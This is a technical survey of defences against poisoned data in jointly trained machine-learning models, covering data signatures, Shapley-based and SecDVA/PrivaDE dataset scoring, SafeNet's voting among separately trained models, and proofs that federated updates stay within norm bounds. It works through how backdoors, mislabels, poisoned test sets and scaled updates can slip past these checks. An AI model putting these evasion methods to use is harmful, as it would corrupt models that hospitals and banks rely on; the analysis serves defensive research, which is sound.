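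A scanner's signature covers the image but not the diagnosis, so a hospital that adds the labels itself can still label malignant scans as benign. To prevent this, the laboratory that examined the tissue would have to sign the image and the diagnosis together. For bank data, the signature should come from the payment network or the bank at the other end of the transfer, because a corrupt bank controls its own ledger. Launderers could still get their trigger signed by making real transfers whose amounts end in the chosen number of cents.

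Owners usually resize, crop or rescale their data before training, but a signature is valid only for the original data. The owner would therefore also have to prove that it converted each record correctly, which adds computation to a proof that already has to cover a signature check for every record.

Signatures also don't stop an owner from choosing which genuine records to submit. A hospital could leave out every melanoma of a certain type, and the signatures on the remaining records would still be valid. If the scanner numbered its images, the other parties could ask for proof that none were missing, but the hospital might have good reasons for some gaps, such as blurred scans or patients who refused consent.

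## Scoring a hidden dataset's usefulness

Signatures and commitments don't show whether a dataset would improve the model. The owners can measure this under MPC before they accept the data. In the simplest version, the servers train one model with the dataset and one without it, test both on the same reference data, and reveal only the difference in accuracy. The Helen paper suggests a similar approach, cross-validation.

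Most recent work on such scores concerns data markets, where a buyer wants to know what a dataset is worth before paying for it. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seller who computes the score alone can exaggerate it, while a buyer who receives the data to compute the score can keep a copy without paying. In joint training, an owner who offers data is in much the same position as the seller, and the other owners are in the buyer's.

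### The Shapley value for three hospitals

When several owners contribute, the gain from one dataset depends on which others are already in. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages an owner's gain over every order in which the owners could join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $I$ is the set of $n$ owners and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained on data from the owners in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the owners in $S$ join before owner $i$.

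Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to train a model to tell malignant scans from benign ones, and guessing is right 50% of the time. C has swapped slightly more than half its labels. Models trained on one hospital's data reach an accuracy of 80% (A), 76% (B) and 44% (C). Models trained on combined data reach 90% (A and B), 74% (A and C), 72% (B and C) and 86% (all three). The table shows how many percentage points each hospital adds when it joins.

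| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 10 | −4 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| B, A, C | 14 | 26 | −4 |
| B, C, A | 14 | 26 | −4 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| C, B, A | 14 | 28 | −6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22 | 19 | −5 |

The three values add up to 36, the joint model's gain over guessing. C's value is negative, so A and B have a reason to leave C out.

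Training a separate model on every combination of owners' data takes seven models for three owners and over a million for twenty. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa avoided this retraining in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2023). Participants in federated learning already train local models, so their protocol, SecSV, combines the local models of each subset in every round and tests the combinations. If two models both classify a test record correctly, SecSV treats their combination as correct on that record without testing it. SecSV ran 7 to 37 times as fast as their first version, which used a single server and computed on encrypted data throughout. The number of combinations still doubles with each additional owner, and the protocol assumes that everyone follows it.

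Peng and colleagues use KNN-Shapley, one of Arc's audit functions, which needs only the training records sorted by distance from each test record. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the single nearest record, and the three records nearest to a benign scan are labelled benign, malignant and benign, in that order. Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, so the mislabelled second record gets a negative score. For three sellers with 65,536 records in total, they needed 3.4 hours to compute each seller's Shapley value with a nearest-neighbour classifier, 43 minutes with logistic regression and 7.6 hours with a small neural network.

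### From accuracy to cheaper scores

For a single sale, Peng and colleagues let the buyer and seller agree on any function of the seller's data and the buyer's private test data, and on whether one or both of them learn the result. The function may compute a model's accuracy or a count. In one of their examples, Amazon wants to know how many of its customers appear on Instagram's list of photography enthusiasts.

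Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, want to score data for a transformer that the buyer also keeps private. Training one under MPC would take too long, so SecDVA estimates in a single step how training would move the model's parameters:

$$\Delta\theta=J^T\,(JJ^T+\zeta I)^{-1}\,(Y-f(X)).$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, $Y-f(X)$ contains its errors on the data, and $\zeta$ is a small constant. SecDVA computes one such movement for the seller's data, $\Delta\theta_D$, and one for the buyer's test data, $\Delta\theta_T$. The score depends on how far the first goes in the direction of the second:

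$$\frac{\langle\Delta\theta_D,\Delta\theta_T\rangle}{\lVert\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the test data require the movement (3, 4), and the seller's data produce (6, 0). The result is 18/25, or 0.72. In tests without encryption, SecDVA's scores mostly tracked a reference measure of data value better than those of five other methods. Under MPC, the simple protocol that Wang and colleagues start from reveals the score to both parties, and SecDVA presumably does the same.

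*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) scores a dataset without estimating the effect of training. The seller picks a small subset to represent its data, and the buyer's model makes predictions for that subset. The score, which both parties learn, combines the model's loss on the subset, the model's uncertainty, and how varied the records are. One experiment weighted these at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, respectively.

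To check the subset, the buyer picks random records from the full dataset, and the seller proves in zero knowledge that each is close to a record in the subset. The timing experiments used 20 challenges. With that many, the seller would still pass about 12% of the time if a tenth of the records had no close match.

PrivaDE saves time by running only the first layers of the model in MPC. The seller runs the middle layers itself, after receiving their weights, and the buyer runs the rest. Zero-knowledge proofs cover a random sample of these calculations. In the experiments, the sample was large enough to catch at least 85% of attempts to falsify 15% of the results.

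### Scoring one dataset and delivering another

A seller could score a good dataset and then deliver a bad one. All three systems therefore require a commitment before scoring, which fixes the data much as Arc's commitments do. They also use maliciously secure MPC, although PrivaDE does some calculations outside MPC and only spot-checks those.

Peng and colleagues publish a hash of the dataset and recompute it from the shares. To save time, the buyer can check a random sample of blocks instead. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the blocks has changed, a sample of $c$ blocks reveals it with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^c$. A sample of 458 blocks gives the buyer a 99% chance of noticing that 1% of the blocks have changed. If only one block in 600 has changed, the same sample misses it almost half the time. Peng and colleagues argue that a seller can hardly raise the score with so few changes, which seems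 right, but a few changed records can be enough for a backdoor.

SecDVA checks the whole dataset and is much faster. It turns the commitment directly into shares with checksums, which takes 2.09 milliseconds for 32 MB. By Wang and colleagues' measurements, the sampled check takes 119 seconds with a standard hash function and 3.5 seconds with the faster hash that Peng and colleagues prefer. But the faster hash is only 128 bits long, so a seller could find two datasets with the same hash in roughly $2^{64}$ attempts. SecDVA's weakness is that it relies on the trading platform, which prepares random numbers for both sides, to follow the protocol and not collude with either.

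In PrivaDE, a data authority examines the records and publishes commitments to them on a blockchain. After scoring, the seller uploads the dataset as an encrypted file, and a smart contract releases the payment when the seller reveals the key. The seller also proves that the key decrypts the file. For the score to apply to what the buyer gets, the proof would also have to show that the file contains the committed records. Wong and colleagues' outline of the sale does not mention this.

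### Running times

| System | Model | Time to score |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Logistic regression, 65,536 records | 208 minutes with the full hash check, 4 seconds with sampling; training not included |
| Wong and colleagues | 3,968 parameters, MNIST | 13 minutes |
| Wong and colleagues | 83,126 parameters, CIFAR-10 | 13 minutes |
| Wong and colleagues | 1,727,588 parameters, CIFAR-100 | 56 minutes |
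| Wang and colleagues | Last attention layer of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer | 2 hours 23 minutes |

PrivaDE's models are reduced copies of larger ones, the largest of which has 4.5 million parameters. Much of the work can happen before the seller's data is available, and the rest took from 45 seconds on MNIST to about 15 minutes on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 model was only 10% accurate before the reduction and 5% after, so the experiment shows little about how useful the score is for a working model.

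Communication could make all of this slower in practice. Both parties in PrivaDE's tests ran on one computer, and the first layers of the CIFAR-100 model alone required 1,355 GB of traffic. Sending that much data would take three hours at one gigabit per second. SecDVA needed 6,674 GB on a simulated 10-gigabit-per-second network.

It is also unclear how much data SecDVA processes in two hours. Wang and colleagues say this is the time for "a data batch", and their batches contain 32 pictures. If they mean one such batch, a dataset of 10,000 pictures would take about a month on the same machine. They tested larger transformers only without MPC.

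Peng and colleagues ran their tests with three sellers and one buyer, using a four-party protocol that needs an honest majority. A single seller and buyer would have to use a two-party protocol, which would probably be much slower.

### Poisoned data with a good score

None of the three papers reports a test with poisoned or mislabelled data, so how their scores respond to an attack has to be worked out from the scores' definitions. Peng and colleagues measured speed and accuracy on ordinary datasets. Wang and colleagues tried datasets that lacked some classes or had pictures in a different style. Wong and colleagues included datasets that had only one class or repeated a single record, and their score generally picked useful data earlier than random choice did.

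A score based on accuracy should fall if many labels are wrong, as it does for hospital C, and so should SecDVA's score. For example, if the model is undecided about every record, reversing all the labels reverses the errors $Y-f(X)$, so the movement $\Delta\theta_D$ and the score change sign. Small amounts of poison are harder to detect. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the buyer has 2,000 test pictures, and with that many, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The eight mislabelled copies that Tramèr and colleagues used to expose one record would change the accuracy too little to distinguish from this sampling error.

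False labels can raise PrivaDE's score, because the score increases with the model's loss. A model has most to learn from records it gets wrong, but a false label also makes a correct prediction count as wrong. Suppose the buyer's model gives a scan's true label a probability of 90% and some other label 5%. Replacing the true label with the other one raises the loss from 0.11 to 3.0. If the loss has a weight of 0.2, mislabelling the whole subset this way would raise the score by almost 0.6, while the uncertainty and variety of the records stay the same. Wong and colleagues rely on the data authority to keep false data out, but that authority has to see every record, which the owners in joint training wanted to avoid.

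Backdoors are a problem for all three. A backdoor can leave accuracy on clean data unchanged, so a score based on that accuracy stays the same and the attacker is paid in full. Suppose the earlier SecDVA example had a third parameter that affects only pictures with the trigger, like the corner pixel's weight in the backdoored digit model. The buyer's clean test data give the movement (3, 4, 0). If the seller's poisoned data give (6, 0, 5), the score is still 0.72, because the projection ignores movement in the third parameter, which creates the backdoor.

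PrivaDE may never run the buyer's model on a poisoned record. A picture with one altered pixel is close to the clean original, so a clean subset can represent the poisoned pictures and pass every challenge. The challenges also compare only the pictures, not their labels.

Wang and colleagues name poisoned data as a threat, but their defense is the commitment, which doesn't help if the seller commits to backdoored data from the start.

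Scores for individual records might detect poison better than scores for whole datasets. A picture of a 1 with a white corner pixel and the label 7 lies close to many ordinary 1s, so the nearest-neighbour method should often give it a negative value. A hundred such pictures among thousands of good ones would have little effect on a score for the whole dataset. But scoring every record would also reveal more about an honest owner's data, and clean-label poison would probably still go undetected.

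### Who supplies the reference data

In a sale, the buyer supplies the test data and wants a low price. Peng and colleagues assume the buyer is honest. They note that a dishonest buyer could enter random test data to lower the score, although it might then lose the sale. They leave protection against this to future work, since a one-time buyer may have no published commitment to check the test data against. SecDVA stops a buyer from breaking the protocol, but only the seller has to commit to its data, so the buyer can still choose misleading test data.

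The buyer can also use the test data to spy on the seller. If Amazon enters a single customer in the matching example, the answer of 1 or 0 reveals whether that person is on Instagram's list. HOLMES has the same problem, since an owner could learn about a competitor's data by choosing the tests.

Joint training has no single buyer, so the owners have to agree on the reference data. In SecSV, every participant contributes a test set, and a corrupt one can poison that as well. With two classes, reversing a share $q$ of the test labels makes a model with accuracy $a$ appear to have accuracy

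$$(1-q)\,a+q\,(100-a)=(1-2q)\,a+100q,$$

if the model is equally accurate on all parts of the test data. Every Shapley value is then multiplied by $1-2q$. If hospital C supplies a third of the test data and reverses all its labels, its own value rises from −5 to −1.7, and the values of A and B shrink to a third. If it supplies 60%, the signs flip: C gets 1, A gets −4.4 and B gets −3.8. SecSV allows test sets of different sizes, so the owners would need to limit each participant's share.

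A public benchmark would prevent this, but an attacker who knows the test data can prepare for it, as Luck and colleagues showed for certified models. An outside body could collect fresh test data and keep it secret, but the score would still depend on what that body collects. If the test set contains no patients with a rare disease, a hospital that contributes records of that disease may score close to zero, even though those records could be the main reason to train together.

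## Voting among separately trained models: SafeNet

A dataset with a backdoor can score well, and if the servers then train one model on everyone's records, the backdoor ends up in the model that all the owners use. SafeNet, the defence that Chaudhari and colleagues propose against the attacks they measured, avoids joint training. Each owner trains a model on its own data, and the finished models vote on every query under MPC. A corrupt owner gets only one vote per query, however heavily it poisons its model.

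### From local training to a vote

Each owner sets aside a random tenth of its records and trains a model on the rest, unencrypted, on its own machines. It then secret-shares the model and the records it set aside. The servers pool these validation records and measure each model's accuracy on all of them. A model whose accuracy exceeds an agreed threshold $\phi$ gets a hidden 1, and any other model gets a hidden 0.

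To answer a query, the servers run every model on the shared input. Each model outputs a row of hidden numbers, with a 1 for the class it predicts and a 0 for every other class. The servers multiply each row by its model's hidden bit, so a rejected model contributes only zeros. They then add the rows, and the client learns which class has the most votes.

The threshold removes models that are plainly bad, such as one trained on reversed labels. It does little against backdoors, because a backdoored model does well on ordinary records. In the experiments, the corrupt owners mix their 100 poisoned pictures with clean data so that their models pass the threshold. But the honest owners never train on those pictures, so their models don't learn the trigger and can outvote the poisoned ones. They can also outvote a corrupt owner that skips training and submits arbitrary numbers as its model. With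 $t$ corrupt owners, the attacker has at most $t$ votes.

A corrupt owner can also put false labels on its validation records, which lowers the measured accuracy of every honest model. If some honest models fell below the threshold $\phi$, the attacker would have removed votes as well as cast its own. The owners therefore have to set $\phi$ low enough that honest models still pass. Suppose $\phi$ is 30% and two of ten owners are corrupt and supply a fifth of the validation records. An honest model that gets all of those records wrong still passes if it is right on more than 37.5% of the others.

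### A guarantee for each answer

The vote counts show how many corrupt owners it would take to change an answer. If the winning class has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$, the answer stays the same whatever any

$$t=\left\lceil\frac{c_1-c_2}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

owners do. Suppose the models of 20 banks vote on a transfer, 14 for "suspicious" and 6 for "legitimate". Each vote that an attacker switches shrinks the lead by two. After three switches the count is 11 to 9, and after four it is 10 to 10, a tie that the attacker might win. The formula gives $\lceil 8/2\rceil-1=3$.

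This works even if up to three of the 20 votes already come from poisoned models. Replacing those votes with honest ones would not change the answer, so the client gets the answer that 20 honest banks would have given. That answer can still be wrong, because 14 honest models may all misjudge the same transfer. A client who learns $t$ also learns roughly how close the vote was, which reveals a little about the owners' models.

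When all 20 votes agree, $t$ reaches its maximum of 9. Three hospitals can tolerate one corrupt member if their models all agree. With two owners, $t$ is never more than 0, so SafeNet would not have protected the two banks in the Helen paper from each other.

### How many corrupt owners the vote can take

Owners will want some idea of this before the first query. Suppose there are $m$ owners, $t$ of them corrupt, and each honest model is wrong with probability $p$. In the worst case, all $t$ poisoned models vote for the same wrong class, and on average $(m-t)p$ honest models join them. The wrong votes stay below half on average if

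$$t+(m-t)p<\frac m2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad t<\frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}.$$

With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate eight corrupt owners if honest models have an error rate of 10%, five if it is 30%, and three if it is 40%.

In the paper's example, ten owners want to tolerate two corrupt ones with $\phi=0.3$, which requires $p$ below 0.375. About 92 validation records are then enough for an honest model to pass the threshold with 99% probability. The models for the clothing pictures are wrong about 28% of the time, so they meet this requirement. In practice, the backdoor was no more successful with three corrupt owners than with two.

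However, a $p$ just under 0.375 would not be much use. The eight honest models would make almost three mistakes on average, so with the two poisoned votes, nearly half the votes would be wrong. With two classes and independent mistakes, the right answer wins outright only about 37% of the time. It wins 80% of the time at $p=0.2$ and 96% at $p=0.1$. With ten classes the vote should do better, because the honest models' mistakes are spread over several wrong answers.

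The assumption that honest models err independently is harder to defend. A badly written 4 is difficult for every model, and models of the same type tend to fail in the same places. In the paper's results on the ten digits, a model trained on one owner's data was right about 80% of the time. If 20 such models erred independently, ten or more of them would be wrong about the same picture only 0.3% of the time, so the vote should be right on more than 99% of pictures, but it was right on only 89.5%. Logistic regression is probably too simple for some digits, and all 20 models share that limitation. The joint model, also a logistic regression, scored 89%.

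The guarantee for a single answer doesn't need this assumption, because it uses the votes the models actually cast. This makes it the more dependable of the two results, although the owners can't calculate it in advance.

### Results against backdoors and targeted attacks

In telling 1s from 7s, the backdoor had a 0% success rate against SafeNet with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned, and accuracy stayed near 99%. A single poisoned owner had been enough to break the joint model. The next table gives the attack success rate against SafeNet on the harder tasks with one poisoned owner. The same attacks on joint training succeeded at least 83% of the time.

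| Task | Backdoor | High-confidence targets | Low-confidence targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits, 20 owners | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, three hidden layers, 10 owners | 0% | 0% | 32% |

SafeNet is most vulnerable on pictures for which a model has low confidence, because honest models disagree about them and one vote may decide the answer. If ten models vote 4 for "shirt", 3 for "T-shirt" and 3 for "coat", the formula gives $t=0$, and one corrupt owner that switches its vote from "shirt" to "T-shirt" changes the answer. As with the joint model, part of the 32% is probably ordinary error. An attacker who can choose its targets still has reason to look for borderline cases, and a money launderer often has that choice, since it decides what its transfers look like.

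Chaudhari and colleagues also calculated what a stronger attacker could do if it picked a new set of corrupt owners for every test picture. A real attacker has to choose its owners before it sees any queries. SafeNet withstood this stronger attacker with up to nine corrupt owners of 20 on the 1s and 7s, and with up to four of ten on the clothing, except for low-confidence targets. For all ten digits, they report only that the attacker's success rate stayed at or below 50% with nine corrupt owners. The limit of nine is too optimistic for that task, because an attack that works on up to half its targets has hardly been defeated.

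### Fast training and slower answers

Before the first query, SafeNet's servers only have to test the models on the validation records, and they never train anything. For the clothing network with three hidden layers, this took four servers 356 seconds, compared with 1,392 seconds for each epoch of joint training. Compared with ten epochs of joint training, SafeNet is 39 times as fast and sends 1/36 as much data. For classifying the ten digits with three semi-honest servers, it is about 240 times as fast.

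These factors depend on the number of epochs and exclude the owners' own training, which takes much less computation because it needs no encryption. An owner that lacks the computing power to train its own model can have the servers train it under MPC. When two of ten owners did this, SafeNet was still 1.8 times as fast as joint training. The owners could also save time by using fewer validation records. In the clothing experiment they contributed about 6,000, far more than the 92 in the paper's example.

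Predictions are slower because the servers have to run every model. On the clothing data, an answer took 26 milliseconds on average instead of 3.5. After about 600,000 predictions, the extra time would cancel out the time saved in training. A hospital may never make that many predictions, but a large bank screening payments would quickly do so.

Chaudhari and colleagues reduce this overhead with transfer learning. All owners start from the same pretrained model and retrain only its last layer or layers. The servers then run the shared layers once per query and run only the retrained layers separately for each owner. On the clothing data, predictions took 1.6 times as long as with a single model, instead of about eight times as long. With ResNet-50, a much larger image network, one prediction under MPC took a minute with a single model or with the vote, and the vote added about 7 MB to 6.5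 GB of traffic.

The pretrained model has to be clean. If someone planted a backdoor in its shared layers, every owner's model could inherit it, and the number of corrupt votes would no longer be limited to $t$.

### What separate training costs in accuracy

The vote was more accurate than an average owner's own model on every dataset in the paper. The gain ranged from four percentage points on the census data to 25 on EMNIST, a handwriting collection in which each of 100 writers acted as an owner. On the digits and the clothing, the vote was about as accurate as the joint model. But these models are small and the data is easy, and a tenth or a twentieth of the records is almost enough to train them.

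CIFAR-10 is harder. There, ten owners retrained the last layer of ResNet-50:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One owner's model | 54.0% |
| SafeNet, no poisoned owners | 62.8% |
| SafeNet, tolerating one poisoned owner | 51.9% |
| SafeNet, tolerating two poisoned owners | 39.8% |
| Joint fine-tuning on all data | about 65% |

If everyone is honest, SafeNet's accuracy is only about two points lower than that of joint training. But an owner who wants to be safe against one corrupt partner gets slightly lower accuracy from the vote than from its own model. This comparison is probably somewhat unfair to SafeNet, because the lower figures seem to be for the worst case and an actual attack might do less damage. Even so, SafeNet offers little protection on this task, where the local models are wrong almost half the time.

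The vote becomes less reliable when owners hold different mixes of classes. Chaudhari and colleagues varied how unevenly the clothing classes were spread over the owners, using a parameter $\alpha$. At very large values all owners have the same mix, and near zero each has only one class. Most experiments use $\alpha=10$. SafeNet still worked reasonably well at $\alpha=1$, but at 0.1 the average model scored only 17% on the validation records, where guessing would give 10%. They advise against using SafeNet in such cases and point out that owners would discover the problem quickly, since testing the models takes little computation. They suggest standard joint training instead, but it has no protection against poisoning.

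SafeNet's reliance on voting is a serious problem for many of the organisations that have a reason to train together. If only one of seven hospitals has seen a rare disease, its model is outvoted six to one on the diagnosis. That model may not even pass the threshold, because most validation records come from hospitals with different patients. A money-laundering pattern that runs across several banks doesn't appear in any single bank's training data, so voting cannot recover it. SafeNet also requires each owner to have complete records, so it can't be used when one owner has the features and another has the labels.

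### Voting by groups of owners

Owners with too little data, or data that are too one-sided, can train models in groups and take a majority vote among the models. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) proposed this for federated learning in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. They draw random groups of $k$ clients, train one model per group, and use the majority prediction. They report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably stays correct whatever a given number of malicious clients do. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88% with 500 groups of ten drawn from 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious.

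A bigger group trains a better model, but each client then takes part in more models. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each group has ten clients, about 18% of all possible groups include at least one malicious client. Each switched vote takes one vote from the winning class and gives one to another, so the winning class needs a lead of about 37 percentage points to be safe. With groups of one, as in SafeNet, malicious clients train 2% of the models, and a lead of more than four points is enough.

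Chaudhari and colleagues compared the two methods on the handwriting of 100 people. They used 100 models for each method, with groups of two and four for the federated method. SafeNet had the higher certified accuracy, especially when many owners had poisoned data. It also needed much less computing, because a group has to train together over many rounds, and each round takes a lot of computing under MPC.

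They did not test non-overlapping groups. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assigns each client to one group by hashing its user ID, so a malicious client again affects only one vote. With 500 groups of about two clients each, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% with 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, five times as many as in the earlier result. A small consortium can't form many such groups, though. If 20 banks form five groups of four, there are only five votes, and even a unanimous answer tolerates two corrupt banks instead of nine.

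No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to use voting among models under MPC. The closest work is again in federated learning, and it deals with unequal data. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 clients who each had pictures of only two digits. A model trained on 0s and 1s has to classify a 7 as one of them, so models trained by groups of similar clients are mostly wrong. The vote among such groups was right only 26.7% of the time without any attack, and SafeNet's single-owner models would have the same problem. *CARVY-FL* therefore puts clients with different digits in the same group. With 50 pictures per client, these mixed groups kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for *FLCert*'s random groups. On Fashion-MNIST, mixed groups also tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as random groups.

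To form the groups, the server compares the clients' updates after one epoch and sorts the clients into types. It sees these updates unencrypted, so under MPC the sorting would have to run on hidden numbers. The owners could instead declare which classes they have, but this would reveal something about their data. Either way, an attacker can lie about its type, which it can't do when groups are random. The method also assumes that different clients have the same kinds of data, so that several groups can each have some of every kind. If only one hospital has data on a rare disease, no group but its own can learn to recognize that disease.

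### Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

A vote also ignores how sure each model is. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that average the models' class probabilities instead. It proves that corrupt models rarely change the answer if the honest models give similar probabilities or if the leading class is far ahead. Much the same condition applies to SafeNet, where borderline pictures are also the easiest to attack.

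In experiments by Dhasade and colleagues, 17 clients had unequal shares of CIFAR-10, and four of them returned whatever probabilities the attacker chose. The strongest of six attacks reduced the accuracy of a plain average to 24.6%. Taking the median for each class, or dropping the most extreme values before averaging, raised this only to 27% or 28%. A small neural network trained to combine the probabilities under attack reached 48.2% accuracy.

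They did not include a simple majority vote or run anything under MPC, so it is unclear how SafeNet would compare. Their network also learns from a tenth of the training data, which the server sets aside. In SafeNet, this data would have to come from the owners, some of whom may be corrupt. A few bad validation records don't matter much when the servers only check whether a model exceeds 30% accuracy, but they could matter more if a network uses them to learn which owners to trust.

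### Adding noise for owner-level privacy

The servers can add random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. Replacing one owner's model moves at most one vote, which changes two counts by 1 each. Adding Laplace noise with scale $2/\epsilon$ to every count therefore makes each answer $\epsilon$-differentially private for an owner's whole dataset. Unlike differential privacy for single records, this guarantee also limits property inference.

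The noise changes some answers. In the vote of 14 to 6, the losing class would win about 3% of the time with $\epsilon=1$ and about 14% with $\epsilon=0.5$. The winner would change more often in closer votes. The guarantee against poisoning also becomes probabilistic, because the servers calculate $t$ from noisy counts.

The privacy bound applies to one answer, and the bounds for separate answers add up. The label-only membership attack *Chameleon* uses 64 queries, which at $\epsilon=1$ per answer gives a total $\epsilon$ of 64 by simple addition. To keep a meaningful bound over the model's lifetime, owners would have to restrict queries severely or accept much more noise.

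Even without noise, separate training should make it harder for an attacker to use poisoned data to learn about other parties' records. The mislabelled copies in the membership attack by Tramèr and colleagues would affect only the attacker's own model, which never trains on the victim's record.

### Poison in other owners' data

SafeNet's guarantee depends on a corrupt owner being able to affect only one model. Other voting defences rely on each record affecting only one model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes one in which a single trainer splits its records into parts without looking at the labels and trains a model on each part. A false label can't move a record to another part, so it affects only one model. SafeNet's division by owner is more useful against a corrupt participant. If the servers pooled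 the data and split it at random among 20 models, 100 poisoned pictures would probably reach nearly all of them.

Records that involve several owners are a problem for this division. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends these guarantees to linked data, such as networks, which requires counting how many parts of the training data a single poisoned item can affect. A transfer between two banks can appear in both banks' records. A corrupt bank could have its customers send harmless payments with the trigger's number of cents to accounts at other banks. Those banks would correctly label the payments legitimate and train on them, and their models might then learn the backdoor too.

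If one corrupt bank can influence three models this way, it must be counted as three votes. The 14 to 6 vote would then be safe against one corrupt bank instead of three. The owners could search their own records for such payments before training, but they would need to know which ending to look for, because the payments are real and correctly labeled.

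## Proving that a hidden model update is within bounds

SafeNet keeps the owners' models separate, whereas federated learning combines the owners' updates to a shared model in every round. Each update lists a proposed change to every weight in the model. With secure aggregation, the server gets only the sum of the updates, divides it by the number of owners and adds the result to the model.

An attacker can control this average by scaling up its update. Suppose 100 participants train a model in which one weight is 0.2, and the attacker wants it to be 0.9. The other 99 each submit an update of 0.001. If the attacker submits 0.7, the weight rises only to about 0.208. If it submits 70, the average is (70 + 0.099)/100, or about 0.701, and the new weight is about 0.901. By multiplying every entry of its update by 100, the attacker can replace the whole model with one it has trained itself.

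A limit on the length of each update prevents this. The length, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the update (3, 4) has length 5. If no update may be longer than $B$, one participant can move the average of 100 updates by at most $B/100$ per round. With $B=1$, the attacker needs at least 70 rounds to raise the weight by 0.7, and the honest participants can push it back in the meantime. Some systems instead limit the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest entry (4 for the update above). This can allow longer updates, since an update with 262,144 entries of 0.01 has an L∞ norm of 0.01 but a length of 5.12.

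Under secure aggregation, the server cannot read the participants' updates to measure their length, so the participants have to prove that their updates are short enough.

### Prio's proofs on shares

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) addresses the same problem in collecting statistics. Suppose a company wants to know how many phones have a certain app. Each phone secret-shares a 1 or a 0 among a few servers, which add up their shares and publish the totals. But a phone that shares 1,000 instead of 1 is counted a thousand times, and no server can detect this from its own share.

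In Prio, each phone therefore also sends a proof that its value $x$ passes a test, such as $x(x-1)=0$. The phone knows $x$, so it does the test's multiplications itself to spare the servers from doing them. It encodes all the left-hand factors in a polynomial $f$ and all the right-hand factors in a polynomial $g$, and sends the servers shares of $h=f\cdot g$. The servers then check that $f(r)\,g(r)=h(r)$ at a random point $r$. This takes one multiplication on shares, however many the test contains. If any of the phone's products is wrong, $f\cdot g$ and $h$ agree at only a few points.

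With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times as slow as collecting the data without privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs made the servers 267 times as slow. The individual answers stay private if at least one server is honest, but the test is reliable only if all of them are. A phone can also still send a false value within the permitted range. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's example, a car that cannot report a speed of 100,000 km/h can still misreport its speed.

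*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists Firefox telemetry and COVID-19 exposure notification analytics among the real deployments that split trust between servers. Both collect statistics. In the early 2020s, the Internet Engineering Task Force began drafting a standard for this kind of data collection that includes a descendant of Prio. For machine learning, *PINE* (2023) adapts the approach to norm bounds on secret-shared vectors, but it is unclear whether anyone trains models this way outside research. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues report in *RoFL* (2021) that companies told them organisations have struggled to set up servers that will not collude, even with help from an outside non-profit.

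### One server or two

RoFL uses a single server. Each participant commits to every weight in its update and proves in zero knowledge that each weight lies in a small range, which limits the L∞ norm. To limit the L2 norm, the participant also commits to the squares of the weights and proves that their sum is small. The L2 check still needs the range proofs, because the square of a huge weight can wrap around modulo a prime and look small.

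*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also uses one server, but the participants check each other's proofs, much as the servers do in Prio. Some checkers may lie, so EIFFeL gives them shares that are points on a polynomial, with more points than are needed to determine it. In the simplest case, the polynomial is a straight line, and if three of four points fall on a line and the other does not, the server knows which checker to ignore. The method works if fewer than about a third of the participants cheat. EIFFeL can enforce any test of a single update that uses only additions, multiplications and public parameters.

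It also removes bad updates and adds up the rest. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that if the server can only abort the round when it detects a bad update, one participant can stop the training by sending one every round.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) offers two versions, ACORN-detect, which aborts when it finds a bad update, and ACORN-robust, which removes bad updates. The masks that hide the updates make removal difficult. Pairs of participants agree on random masks, which one adds and the other subtracts, so that they cancel in the sum. A participant can therefore ruin the sum with a wrong mask even if its update is within bounds. In ACORN-detect, the participants jointly prove that all the masks add up correctly, but if the proof fails, the server cannot tell who cheated. In ACORN-robust, each pair commits to its shared masks, so the server can find the mismatch.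 This takes extra rounds of communication, whose number grows logarithmically with the number of participants.

ELSA goes back to two servers, which compute each update's squared length on shares using Beaver triples. The servers would take much longer to prepare the triples together, so the participants supply them and the servers check them before use. A malicious server cannot see an individual update as long as the other server is honest, but it can falsify the length check. *SCIF* criticizes Prio, ELSA and two related systems because, with malicious servers, they mainly guarantee privacy and not valid inputs. This is a serious gap for banks that run the servers themselves, since a corrupt bank with a server could let its own oversized update through.

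| System | Servers | Check | What happens to a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | One | L2 or L∞ norm | Discarded if its proof fails; wrong masks abort the round |
| EIFFeL | One, with participants as checkers | Any public test of a single update | Removed |
| ACORN-detect | One | L2 or L∞ norm, number of non-zero entries | Round aborted |
| ACORN-robust | One | Same as ACORN-detect | Removed |
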